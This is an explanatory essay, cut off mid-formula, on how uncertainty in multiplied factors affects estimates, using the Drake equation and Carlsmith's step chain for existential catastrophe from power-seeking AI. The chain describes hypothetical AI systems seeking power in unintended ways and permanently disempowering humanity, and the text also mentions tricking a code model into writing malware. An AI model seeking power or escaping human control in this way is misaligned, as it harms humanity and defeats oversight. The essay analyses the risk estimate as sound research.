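# Parameter uncertainty in multiplied risk estimates, from the Drake equation to AI catastrophe

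## Estimates made by multiplying uncertain factors

Some quantities cannot be counted or measured directly, such as the number of technological civilisations in the Milky Way or the chance that a technology still under development will lead to disaster. A common way to estimate such a quantity is to break it into factors, estimate each one and multiply them. Each factor usually gets a single value, called a point estimate, even when the person supplying it has little idea what the true value is. This ignorance about the factors' values is called parameter uncertainty. When several factors are uncertain, multiplying them can produce a very wide range of possible answers. An analyst can show this range by giving each factor a probability distribution (a range of possible values with a weight on each) and calculating the distribution of the product.

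Two well-known estimates have this form, one from astronomy and one about artificial intelligence.

### The Drake equation

In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake had to set the agenda for a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, on the search for signals from other civilisations. As Drake (2010) tells it, he listed the things one would need to know, then noticed that the items multiplied together gave the number of civilisations that astronomers might detect, N:

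$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

- $R_*$ is the number of suitable stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- $f_p$ is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- $n_e$ is the number of planets in each such system with an environment fit for life.
- $f_l$ is the fraction of those planets on which life appears.
- $f_i$ is the fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence evolves.
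- $f_c$ is the fraction of intelligent species that develop a technology detectable from afar.
- $L$ is the average number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable.

The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* explains the equation with Drake's own analogy. The number of students at a university is about the number who enter each year multiplied by the number of years they stay, so 1,000 entrants a year on a four-year course make about 4,000 students. Similarly, the first six factors give the number of detectable civilisations that arise in the galaxy each year, and L is the number of years they remain detectable.

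Drake recalled in *Reflections on the Equation* (2013) that astronomers at the time knew only one of the seven factors, the rate of star formation, fairly accurately, and had to estimate the rest from indirect evidence or "informed guesses". Astronomers have since discovered thousands of planets around other stars, which lets them estimate $f_p$ well and $n_e$ less firmly. Earth is still the only known example for the remaining four factors.

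### The Carlsmith chain

The second estimate comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It considers one route to existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential), in which people build AI systems and lose control of them, and the systems take power permanently. Carlsmith split this route into six steps, all to happen by 2070, and gave each a credence, which is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.65 in a claim is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 65 of the 100 balls are red.

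He had in mind what he called APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent the effects of gaining power over humans. Each credence in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, and the last column gives the running product.

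| Step, by 2070 | Credence, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
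| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six steps. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He does not seem to have published new values for the separate steps, as *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, points out. Readers therefore cannot tell which values changed. Both totals are old and may not reflect his current view.

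The chain and the equation are similar in form because both use conditional factors. Drake's $f_i$ is a fraction of the planets that already have life, and Carlsmith's fourth credence assumes the first three steps have occurred. But Drake's N is a count that could run to millions, while the product of the chain is a probability. It therefore can't exceed its smallest factor, and adding a step can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

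### Why people break a question up

Carlsmith gave separate numbers for each step mainly to communicate more clearly. He thought rough numbers were preferable to phrases like "significant risk", and separate numbers let people find out where they disagree. If one person puts the total at 5% and another at 50%, they have little to discuss until they learn that most of the gap comes from, say, step 3. He added in a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post in which he released the draft, that leaving a claim whole can obscure how many things must all hold for it to be true. A commenter with forecasting experience agreed, saying that people tend to overrate the chance that "something happens" and that going through the steps corrects for this.

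The evidence is mixed on whether breaking a quantity into parts makes estimates more accurate. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had some of their 280 participants guess quantities outright while others estimated the parts. They measured error as the factor by which an answer differed from the true value. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, outright guesses were typically off by a factor of 93, and estimates built from parts by a factor of 1.9. Decomposition did better on five of the six very large quantities, though only three of those five gains were statistically clear. It did worse on three of the four small quantities. The worst case was the number of Argentines who emigrate to the United States each year, where the typical error grew from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

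MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions under which decomposition should work: the target is hard to estimate, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction. (Two overestimates of 20% multiply into one of 44%, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.) Drake's N clearly meets the first condition, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second, because nobody has a much better idea of L than of N. The experiment is weak support at best for the Carlsmith chain, since its participants were estimating amounts and Carlsmith was estimating the probability of an event. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post about yes-or-no forecasts like Carlsmith's, quotes a 2006 review of research on judgmental forecasting that attributed many proposals for decomposition partly to "an act of faith".

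Multiplying a long chain of steps may also give too low an estimate. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this problem the multiple stage fallacy, and Carlsmith lists three versions of it. First, people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true when they estimate the later ones, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. Second, they may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, which lowers the total as the argument is divided into more steps. Someone who never goes above 80% will reach at most 51% with three steps and 26% with six. Third, the conclusion may come true even if one of the steps is false. To check for the second problem, Carlsmith regrouped his six steps into three and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). He conceded that this was a weak safeguard because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

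### What a single value leaves out

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that anyone who multiplies point estimates is implicitly claiming complete certainty about every factor. Hardly anyone is that certain of their own numbers. Carlsmith called his "highly-unstable". In his replies under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he reported that the total was about 0.1% with low-end values for every step and about 40% with high-end values. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

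A range like that is better than a single figure of 5%, but it doesn't show how likely its two ends are. The bottom requires a low value at every step, and the top requires a high value at every step. Judging how likely those combinations are requires a distribution, which gives the probabilities of different values as well as their limits.

All of this concerns parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about a model's values but not its form. If the third credence in the chain could be 10% or 80% instead of 40%, the total becomes 1.3% or 10%. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right factors and combines them in the right way. For example, if three independent events each have a 50% probability, the probability of catastrophe is 12.5% if it needs all three and 87.5% if any one is enough. Critics of the Carlsmith chain have raised a structural objection. In *Eli's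 review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland says the framing may bias everyone who uses it towards low answers. He compares his worry to that of the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thought it might be more natural to break the risk into alternative routes to catastrophe than into steps that must all happen. Putting distributions on the six steps does not settle that dispute.

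### Mean, median and geometric mean

There is more than one way to reduce a quantity's many possible values to a single figure, and a demonstration from Drake's lectures shows how far apart the results can be. He would ask everyone in the audience to write down an estimate of L, then have someone work out the average. In his worked example, 90 people out of 100 write 100 years, 9 write 2,000 years and one writes a billion.

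The mean is the ordinary average, with each value weighted by its probability (here, the share of people who gave it). It is about ten million years, and nearly all of that comes from one slip of paper. The median, which has half the probability below it and half above, is 100 years. The geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm. In powers of ten, the three answers are 2, 3.3 and 9, and their weighted average is about 2.19, so the geometric mean is $10^{2.19}$, or roughly 154 years. Drake used the mean and took it as a sign that L may be larger than people imagine.

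When the values are themselves probabilities, the geometric mean of the probabilities can differ from the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose two forecasts for the same event are 10% and 90%. The geometric mean of these probabilities is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 30%. The probabilities that the event will not happen are 90% and 10%, so their geometric mean is also 30%, and the two results add up to 60% instead of 100%. Using odds avoids this problem. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the two forecasts become odds of 1/9 and 9. The geometric mean of the odds is 1, which converts back to a probability of 50%, and the same calculation gives 50% for the event not happening. For small probabilities, the two methods give nearly the same result. With forecasts of 1% and 4%, both give 2.0%.

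### Monte Carlo simulation

Multiplying distributions by hand is rarely practical, so analysts generally do it on a computer using Monte Carlo simulation, which has four steps.

1. Draw a value at random for every factor from that factor's distribution, so that heavily weighted values turn up more often.
2. Multiply the values together.
3. Record the product.
4. Repeat, thousands of times.

Suppose someone has put a distribution on each step of the Carlsmith chain and draws one value from each. In an invented example, the first draw is 52%, 90%, 25%, 70%, 15% and 97%, which multiplies to 1.2%. The second is 80%, 85%, 60%, 80%, 65% and 95%, which multiplies to 20%. After 10,000 rounds there are 10,000 products, from which the mean and median can be calculated. The share of products below 1% gives the probability that the product is that low.

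The computer's result depends only on the distributions somebody chose and on any assumption about how the factors are related. In the simplest version, the computer draws each factor independently, so a high value at step 3 doesn't make a high value at step 5 more likely. Carlsmith tried a rough simulation, which narrowed his range of 0.1% to 40% a little, but he warned that it failed to capture some of the correlations between his steps.

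Others have relied far more heavily on the technique. Sandberg and colleagues used it to argue that an empty galaxy is quite plausible on present knowledge, and *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applied it to a version of the Carlsmith chain and got a best estimate of 1.6%. Both replace single values with distributions but still multiply the factors.

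## Deciding what each distribution describes and how wide it should be

Anyone setting up a Monte Carlo simulation has to choose a distribution for each factor, and they need to know what the distribution describes before choosing its shape or width. This is easy for some factors. For example, the rate at which life starts on suitable planets is a physical quantity with a true value, even if nobody ever learns it, and the distribution shows how plausible each candidate value is.

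Carlsmith's fifth step is harder because it concerns a single course of events, in which AI systems that have already caused enormous damage either go on to disempower nearly all of humanity or don't. Carlsmith gave disempowerment a credence of 40%. If somebody replaces that with a range from 10% to 80%, it isn't obvious what the range describes, because we can only observe whether disempowerment happens, not its probability.

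### Probability of frequency

The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, dealt with this problem by distinguishing "probability" from "frequency". They used "probability" to mean a credence, and "frequency" to mean the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. A frequency is a measurable number, even if the trials exist only in a thought experiment.

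One can then ask two different questions about a coin. What is the probability of heads on the next toss? The answer is one number. What share of the next 10,000 tosses will be heads? That share is an unknown quantity, so the answer is a curve with a weight on each possible share. Kaplan and Garrick called this way of describing uncertainty "probability of frequency". If φ is the frequency of heads and p(φ) is the curve, the answer to the first question follows from the answer to the second:

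$$P(\text{heads on the next toss}) = \int_0^1 \varphi \, p(\varphi)\, d\varphi$$

The right-hand side is the mean of the curve, but the mean doesn't determine the curve. Someone who is sure a coin is fair and someone who thinks it has either two heads or two tails may both put 50% on heads for the next toss, yet they predict very different results from 10,000 tosses.

A blog post, *Foundations of Higher Order Probability* (2010), illustrates the difference with a bag of coins. Half the coins land heads a third of the time, and the other half land heads two thirds of the time. If someone repeatedly draws a coin, tosses it once and puts it back, heads will come up 50% of the time in the long run. If they keep tossing the same coin, the long-run figure will be either a third or two thirds. These are different experiments, so their results don't conflict.

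Some of Drake's factors fit this scheme well. The fraction of suitable planets on which life appears is a frequency that a complete survey of the galaxy would determine. For actions that people take only once, Kaplan and Garrick suggested imagining the same action repeated many times and counting how often each outcome occurred. This makes sense for a turbine at a nuclear plant, which one can picture running for millions of years. It makes less sense for AI, because rerunning this century yields a frequency only after somebody decides what stays the same in each rerun and what may vary. If every detail stays the same, the outcome presumably does too, and the frequency is 0% or 100%. If only the technical difficulty of controlling AI stays the same, while politics and luck vary, the frequency could be anywhere in between.

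### Probabilities of probabilities

A distribution over probabilities is a second-order distribution, and philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether it means anything. *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman 2016, first published in 1986) built a mathematical framework for statements such as "the 'true' probability of this event probably lies between 0.2 and 0.4". The framework allows the "true" probability to be the objective one, the one an expert assigns, or the one someone would eventually assign with fuller knowledge.

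The objective reading suits a biased coin, where a physical mechanism produces heads at some steady rate. A one-off AI catastrophe has no obvious counterpart to that mechanism. Some people reject objective probabilities entirely. In a mailing-list exchange, *"Higher-order" probabilities* (2001), Kathryn Blackmond Laskey asked whether using higher-order probabilities commits anyone to believing that definite "true" probabilities exist. The reply was that the physicist E. T. Jaynes would call talk of "true" probabilities a mind-projection fallacy, because it treats a person's state of information as a property of the world.

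The fuller-knowledge reading avoids this objection. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, a 1987 paper by the computer scientist Pearl, developed it from an idea of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. On this view, a person is unsure of a probability when they can think of fairly likely contingencies that would change it a lot if true. Pearl's example compares an ordinary coin with one that a gambler made in his basement. The gambler's coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of being biased to 60% heads and a 10% chance of being biased to 40% heads. Both coins have a 50% probability of heads on the next toss. But further information could move the probability for the gambler's coin to 40% or 60%, whereas nothing one is likely to learn about the ordinary coin would move its probability much.

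His other example is a football match. The home team's chances depend on whether its star player is suspended, whether the pitch is wet and whether the players have been promised a bonus. These unknowns combine into eight scenarios, in which the probability of a win runs from 40% to 70% with a mean of 53%. The forecaster needs no additional theory to get the range, because it comes from the same model as the 53%. Pearl concluded that probabilities of probabilities add nothing to ordinary probability theory. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, presented at the same workshop, Kyburg similarly concluded that one can always replace them with ordinary probabilities over combinations of events.

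This gives a range on Carlsmith's fifth step a definite meaning, provided that somebody lists the contingencies. In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is an even chance that governments react to the first disasters by shutting systems down quickly. The analyst puts the step at 15% if they do and 65% if they don't. The mean is still 40%, but the two values now correspond to different government responses, which people could investigate.

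However, the width depends on which contingencies the analyst picks. De Finetti warned, as Pearl reports, that a clever choice can produce any spread without changing the overall probability. For example, suppose a hidden bell rings if a coin lands heads and stays silent otherwise. The probability of heads is 100% given a ring and 0% given silence, yet learning that the bell exists wouldn't make anyone less confident that a normal coin has a 50% chance of heads. Pearl's solution was to exclude consequences of the event and count only its causes, along with other possible causes of whatever evidence has come in. The analyst must still choose how detailed the model should be. If it included the coin's exact position and momentum, the probability of heads would again vary between 0% and 100%. So a reader learns little from a range of 10% to 80% unless the contingencies are stated.

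Whatever contingencies the analyst chooses, the law of total probability fixes the average. If $C_1, C_2, \dots$ are contingencies of which exactly one is true, the probability of an event E is

$$P(E) = \sum_i P(C_i)\,P(E \mid C_i)$$

Suppose someone has a 40% credence that a candidate is "70% likely" to win an election and a 60% credence that she is "45% likely" to win. Their overall credence that she will win is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 55%. Marschak's *Personal Probabilities of Probabilities* discusses a definition of probability as whatever a consistent person's choices between bets reveal. By that definition, a single bet on the election reveals only the 55%. Pearl likewise observed that nobody could distinguish this person's bet on one event from the bet of someone who had simply held 55% from the start. The case for treating the mean as the betting probability begins with this observation.

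Averaging loses more when the uncertain factor is a frequency across many cases. Suppose someone thinks life appears on either one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, and considers the two equally likely. The average, about 5%, is the right probability that a randomly chosen suitable planet has life. But it is the wrong frequency for the galaxy in both cases, because life appears either twice that often or on hardly any planets.

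### Two people who both answer 50%

The survey behind *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* asked 42 people for a single number at each step of a Carlsmith-style chain, but not how unsure they were of those numbers. One reader of the essay showed why this matters by imagining two respondents who both put the probability of catastrophe at 50%.

The first respondent is certain that an actual coin toss in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives. The second thinks that making AI safe is equally likely to be very easy, giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving, or very hard, giving it a 1% chance. The second respondent's probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 99% = 50%. The survey records 50% for both, although further research could move the second respondent to about 1% or 99% and would leave the first at 50%.

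The spread of answers in a survey doesn't measure how uncertain each respondent is. If everyone resembled the first respondent, the answers would form a single spike at 50%. They would form the same spike if everyone resembled the second, even though each person would then have a very wide distribution in mind. Answers can also be widely spread when nobody is in doubt, as when one person is firmly convinced of 5% and another of 90%.

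In Gaifman's terms, survey data fit the reading on which the unknown is an expert's probability, since they show what a randomly chosen respondent would say. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* goes further by presenting its results as the chances of living in a low-risk or a high-risk world. In a reply to a critic, its author defended this by comparing it to buying a house where the annual risk of fire is 50% if a bad electrician did the wiring and about 1% otherwise. The buyer can find out who did the work and act on the answer. That example works because it specifies what the risk depends on, but the survey answers don't identify any such fact, so it is unclear what anyone would check to discover which "world" they were in.

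Someone who learns that other informed people give a step a probability ten times lower should probably become less sure of their own estimate. How much less depends on why the others disagree, and a list of percentages doesn't include their reasons.

### Choosing a shape

Analysts most often pick from five shapes, which differ mainly in how much weight they put on extreme values.

- **Uniform.** Intervals of equal length get equal weight, so a value between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 51% and 52%. Very small values are therefore rare.
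- **Log-uniform.** Intervals of equal ratio get equal weight, so a value between 0.1% and 1% is as likely as one between 1% and 10%. This suits someone who has no idea of the order of magnitude but can name firm limits.
- **Lognormal.** The logarithm follows a bell curve. Values near the median (in ratio terms) are the most likely, and there is no upper limit.
- **Beta.** This has two parameters, a and b, and stays between 0 and 1. The mean is a/(a+b), and larger parameters make it narrower. With both equal to 1 it is uniform, and with both below 1 it piles up near 0 and 1.
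- **Logit-normal.** The logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve. It also stays between 0 and 1, and suits someone who thinks in terms of being wrong by a factor of so many in the odds.

These choices matter even when everyone agrees on the interval. Suppose an analyst says only that a step's probability lies between 1% and 90%. In the table, those figures are hard limits for the uniform and log-uniform distributions. For the others, they are the ends of a 90% interval, with 5% of the weight below and 5% above.

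| Shape fitted to "1% to 90%" | Median | Mean | Chance that the value is below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 46% | 46% | 4% |
| Beta | 32% | 37% | 15% |
| Logit-normal | 23% | 33% | 20% |
| Lognormal | 9% | 24% | 32% |
| Log-uniform | 9% | 20% | 36% |

An interval alone leaves out most of the information a simulation needs. The mean more than doubles from the bottom row to the top, and the chance of a value below 5% differs by a factor of eight.

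The log-uniform distribution is especially sensitive to its lower limit. It gives every factor of ten the same weight, so it can't extend to zero, and the analyst has to choose a lower limit. Moving that limit here from 1% to 0.01% cuts the median from 9% to about 1% and halves the mean, yet few people could explain why they chose one limit over the other.

The lognormal has a different problem when the factor is a probability, because some of its draws can exceed 100%. In the table, about 4% do. With six such factors, nearly a quarter of the rounds in a simulation would contain at least one impossible value. The analyst can discard those values or cap them at 100%, but then the distribution no longer has the intended mean and median. Rates don't have this upper limit, since life can start once in a billion years or a thousand times a year. If a step depends on a rate, the analyst can therefore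 put the lognormal on the rate and convert each draw to a probability. If events occur at random at an average rate r, the probability of at least one in a period t is $1 - e^{-rt}$, which never exceeds 1. For example, if the expected number of events in the period is two, the probability of at least one is 86%.

For a probability with no rate behind it, the beta and logit-normal are safer, but their tails differ. In the table, the logit-normal puts more weight than the beta on values below 5%, but its weight falls off faster very close to zero. The tail is worth checking before reporting the chance that a product is as small as one in a million, because that chance may come from the shape of the chosen curve rather than from any evidence about such values.

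None of these curves is required, since a short list of values with a weight on each is also a valid distribution. *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations* (Kaplan, 1981) recommended replacing uncertain parameters with distributions and noted that practical calculations always have to divide continuous curves into pieces or truncate them. A weighted list is the natural form for Pearl's contingencies, because every value on it has a stated reason for being there.

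### Finding the width

The best source of width is evidence about the factor itself. Kaplan and Garrick describe an engineer who wants to know how often the turbine at a particular plant trips (shuts itself down). The engineer has general knowledge of the design, the plant's own record of so many trips in so many years, and the records of similar plants. General knowledge and the other plants' records supply a starting distribution, or prior. Bayes' theorem then combines it with the plant's own record, E:

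$$p(\varphi \mid E) = \frac{p(\varphi)\,p(E \mid \varphi)}{p(E)}$$

The more likely a candidate frequency φ would have made the record, the more weight it gains. The denominator only makes the weights add up to 1. For example, if we start from a uniform prior on a probability and observe an event in 3 out of 10 trials, the result is a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 8, whose 90% interval runs from 14% to 56%. After 30 out of 100, the interval is 23% to 38%. The amount of evidence determines most of the width in this example, so nobody has to choose it.

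No such record exists for Carlsmith's steps. We have no set of past cases in which misaligned AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, so we can't count how many went on to disempower humanity. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, think that some uncertainty about AI can't be meaningfully quantified at all. For uncertainty that can be quantified, their tools include second-order probabilities, probability intervals and fuzzy logic. They worry more about general-purpose systems, since people can adapt these to uses that nobody foresaw. They point out that it is easy to predict that somebody will trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but unclear how to give that a probability before the system is in wide use.

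Kaplan and Garrick held nearly the opposite view, that probability is needed precisely when data are scarce. They were willing to assign a frequency even to the category of accidents that no one has thought of yet, by applying Bayes' theorem to the fact that none has happened so far. They also claimed that any two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same curve. That is plausible for turbines, where a long record overwhelms the prior. For a step with no record, the curve depends almost entirely on the prior, and two sensible analysts could start from different rows of the table above. A distribution can still be useful there, but readers should treat it as a description of one analyst's judgement.

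When records are missing, analysts usually ask people for intervals, which tend to be too narrow. When psychologists ask for ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time, the ranges typically contain it much less often. Correcting for this can greatly widen a skewed distribution. Suppose an expert gives 1 to 100 as a 90% interval for some rate, and an analyst fits a lognormal with a median of 10. If the expert's "90%" intervals contain the true value only half the time, the actual 90% interval should run from about 0.04 to 2,700.

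One remedy is to test the expert on questions with known answers and widen their intervals accordingly. This works for everyday quantities but is much less helpful for rare events, because checking whether someone's "one in a million" forecasts come true at the right rate would take roughly a million of them.

The wording of a question can affect the answer more than anything the respondent knows. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but one in 30 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison. Neither figure probably reflects a settled opinion, and a distribution built from one version of the question would leave out nearly all of the variation caused by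 wording.

Answers of exactly 0% or 100% cause additional problems. A zero at one step makes the whole product zero, whatever the other five estimates are. Zero also has no logarithm, and 100% has no finite odds, so a geometric mean breaks down. Most people who write 0% probably mean "too small to bother with", so *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. As its author admits, this left a respondent who had written 99.9% looking more certain than one who had written 100%. Replacing 0% with 1% may also be far too high, since in the tournament the highest answer from a group of skilled forecasters on extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest. The replacement value hardly affects an ordinary mean, but using 0.01% instead of 1% for a single answer out of 42 lowers the geometric mean by about 10%.

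The remaining common source is other people's published figures. Sandberg and colleagues collected estimates of each Drake factor from the literature, then built synthetic estimates by drawing each factor from a different, randomly chosen paper and multiplying them. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* did the same with its survey respondents. The method takes little work, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a curve. But it measures disagreement, with all the limits of the two-respondent example, and the amount of disagreement depends on who is asked. In the tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among the skilled forecasters and 3% among AI experts, so a pool of either group alone would leave out much of the disagreement between them.

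Mixing people's answers also lets an outlier affect more of the products. Suppose one of 42 respondents gives extremely low answers at three of the six steps. If the analyst multiplies each person's own answers together, that respondent affects one product in 42, or 2.4%. In synthetic estimates, at least one of the three low answers appears in about 7% of the products. Some groups trim their data for this reason. The forecasting group Samotsvety, for example, dropped the highest and lowest of seven forecasts for each component of a nuclear risk estimate. In the *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* survey, trimming raised the headline figure several-fold. An extreme answer may come from someone who misread the question, or from the one person who noticed something the others missed, and the analyst can't tell which from the number alone. It makes sense to ask the respondent where possible, and otherwise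 to report the result with and without trimming.

### What a best guess stands for

Many sources give a single "best guess". To build a distribution around it, an analyst has to decide whether it is the mean, the median or the mode (the most likely value). These are equal in a symmetrical bell curve but can be far apart in a lognormal distribution.

Suppose an expert's best guess for a rate is 10, and the 90% interval spans a factor of ten either side of the median. If 10 is the mean, the median is about 4. If 10 is the median, the mean is about 27. If 10 is the mode, which is what "most likely value" literally means, the median is about 71 and the mean about 190. So the same best guess and relative width can imply means that differ by a factor of 19. Asking for percentiles avoids this ambiguity, because an expert asked for a value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below is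 clearly giving a median.

For a one-off event, the law of total probability suggests that a stated probability is a mean, because a consistent person who states a credence has already averaged over their own doubts. The second of the two imagined respondents, for example, considers 1% and 99% the likely values and says 50%, which is their average. In replies to readers about *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, its author instead treated figures like Carlsmith's as point estimates, or most likely values, with uncertainty still to be added. He compared them to results from cancer drug trials, where a drug may come out 50% ahead of its rivals even though the trial cannot rule out that it is no better.

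The parallel is weaker than it looks. A drug's effectiveness is a quantity, and a trial's estimate of it can fall anywhere within the range of plausible values, whereas Carlsmith was reporting how confident he was that an event would happen. People do state credences carelessly, and some survey respondents may well have given the first value that seemed likely. Their answers would then need correcting, but widening the distribution does not by itself correct them.

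The choice matters once an analyst replaces the number with a distribution. If a person's credence in an event is 5%, an analyst might show doubt about it with a logit-normal distribution that has a median of 5% and a 90% interval from 0.4% to 38%. The mean of that distribution is 10%, so the analyst has doubled the person's probability while meaning only to add uncertainty. To keep the credence at 5%, the analyst has to set the mean at 5%, which puts the median lower.

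## Multiplying the distributions: why the mean, median and geometric mean separate

When every factor has a distribution, so does the product. Its mean, median and geometric mean may differ by a factor of two, or of several hundred, even though all three are calculated from the same beliefs. In an invented example, an analyst considers a chain of six steps and thinks each is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%. Each step depends on a contingency of the kind Pearl described, and learning how one turned out would give the analyst no information about the other five.

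Six steps with two possible values each give 64 equally likely combinations, and the product depends only on how many of the steps are at 90%.

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Product | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.22% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.66% | 3% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% | 13% |
| 4 | 15 | 5.9% | 30% |
| 5 | 6 | 18% | 36% |
| 6 | 1 | 53% | 18% |

The mean of the 64 products is 4.7%, while the median and the geometric mean of the odds are both 2.0%. The product is below 3% in 42 of the 64 combinations, so there is a 66% chance that someone who learned all six answers would put the risk below 3%. The analyst can therefore say without contradiction that the probability of catastrophe is 4.7% and that it would probably drop below 3% with better information.

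### Multiplying the means

For independent factors, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. To see why, take two factors, X and Y, and write E for the mean:

$$E[XY] = \sum_x \sum_y xy\,P(X=x)\,P(Y=y) = \Big(\sum_x x\,P(X=x)\Big)\Big(\sum_y y\,P(Y=y)\Big) = E[X]\,E[Y]$$

The first equality holds because X and Y are independent, so the probability of a pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. The second equality only rearranges the sum. The same argument extends to a third factor, with XY as a single factor, and so on up to six. Each step in the example has a mean of 60%, so the product has a mean of 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

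This calculation uses only the six means, so widening a factor's distribution without changing its mean doesn't change the result. An analyst who is certain that each step has a probability of exactly 60% also gets 4.7%. So does one who thinks each step is either impossible or inevitable and puts 60% on inevitable. For that analyst, the product is 100% with probability 4.7% and zero otherwise, so the median is zero.

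This rule assumes that the analyst's uncertainties about the six values are independent. The events themselves can be closely connected, since each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. But if a high value at one step made high values at the others more likely, the mean of the product would be above 4.7%.

### Adding the logarithms

The geometric mean of a product is the product of the factors' geometric means, whether or not the factors are independent. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, so the average logarithm of the product is the sum of their average logarithms. In the example, the geometric mean of 30% and 90% is √(0.3 × 0.9), or about 52%, so the geometric mean of the product of the six factors is about 0.52⁶, or 2.0%.

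A geometric mean is always below the ordinary mean unless there is only one possible value. For two equally likely values a and b, the difference is

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \sqrt{ab} = \frac{(\sqrt{a}-\sqrt{b})^2}{2}$$

which is a square and so cannot be negative. At one step the gap looks small, with 52% only 13% lower than 60%. Over six steps it compounds, and the geometric mean of the product ends up 58% below the mean.

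The gap arises because a low value shrinks a product by a larger factor than an equally distant high value raises it. Both 30% and 90% are 30 points from 60%, but replacing 60% with 30% halves the product, while replacing it with 90% multiplies the product by 1.5. A step at 30% and a step at 90% multiply to 27%, compared with 36% for two steps at 60%. Also, because a probability can't exceed 100%, a step at 60% can rise by a factor of at most 1.67, but it can fall by any factor.

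Uncertainty lowers the risk in most combinations, because a low draw reduces the product by a larger factor than a high draw raises it. It does not lower the mean, which also includes the few combinations in which nearly every step is high. Only 7 of the 64 combinations have five or six steps at 90%, but they supply more than half of the mean. If all 64 combinations were real worlds, we should expect about three catastrophes among them. The 42 worlds with a risk below 3% would account for only about half a catastrophe on average, and the other 22 would account for the remaining two and a half.

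The median has no general multiplication rule. In the example, it equals the geometric mean of the probabilities because each step's distribution is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. Other distributions can raise the median instead. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of being 65% and a 10% chance of being 15%. The mean is still 60% per step and 4.7% for the product. But all six steps have a 53% chance of being at 65%, so the median of the product is 0.65⁶, or 7.5%. The geometric mean is 3.1%. Replacing certain factors with uncertain ones that have the same mean always lowers the geometric mean, but it can raise the median when the distributions are strongly left-skewed, as they are here.

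The geometric mean of the odds doesn't multiply across steps either, which makes it easy to misuse. The result depends on whether an analyst averages before or after multiplying. At a single step, 30% and 90% correspond to odds of 3/7 and 9. Their geometric mean is 1.96, which converts back to a probability of 66%. Six steps at 66% multiply to 8.5%, about four times the 2.0% given by the geometric mean of the odds of the 64 products.

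### The lognormal case

When many independent factors multiply, the logarithm of their product is the sum of their logarithms. If no term dominates, this sum tends towards a normal distribution, so the product tends towards a lognormal distribution.

A US military model for deciding how close people may be to stored explosives multiplies the yearly chance of an explosion, the chance that the explosion kills someone who is present, the time people spend nearby and some other factors. In *Updates to Uncertainty Model within the DoW Risk-Based Explosives Siting Methodology*, Conway, Tatom and colleagues (2026) describe simulations that gave the factors triangular, normal or mixed distributions. They judged the resulting risks close enough to lognormal for their purposes.

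If the logarithm of a lognormal quantity has mean μ and variance σ², then

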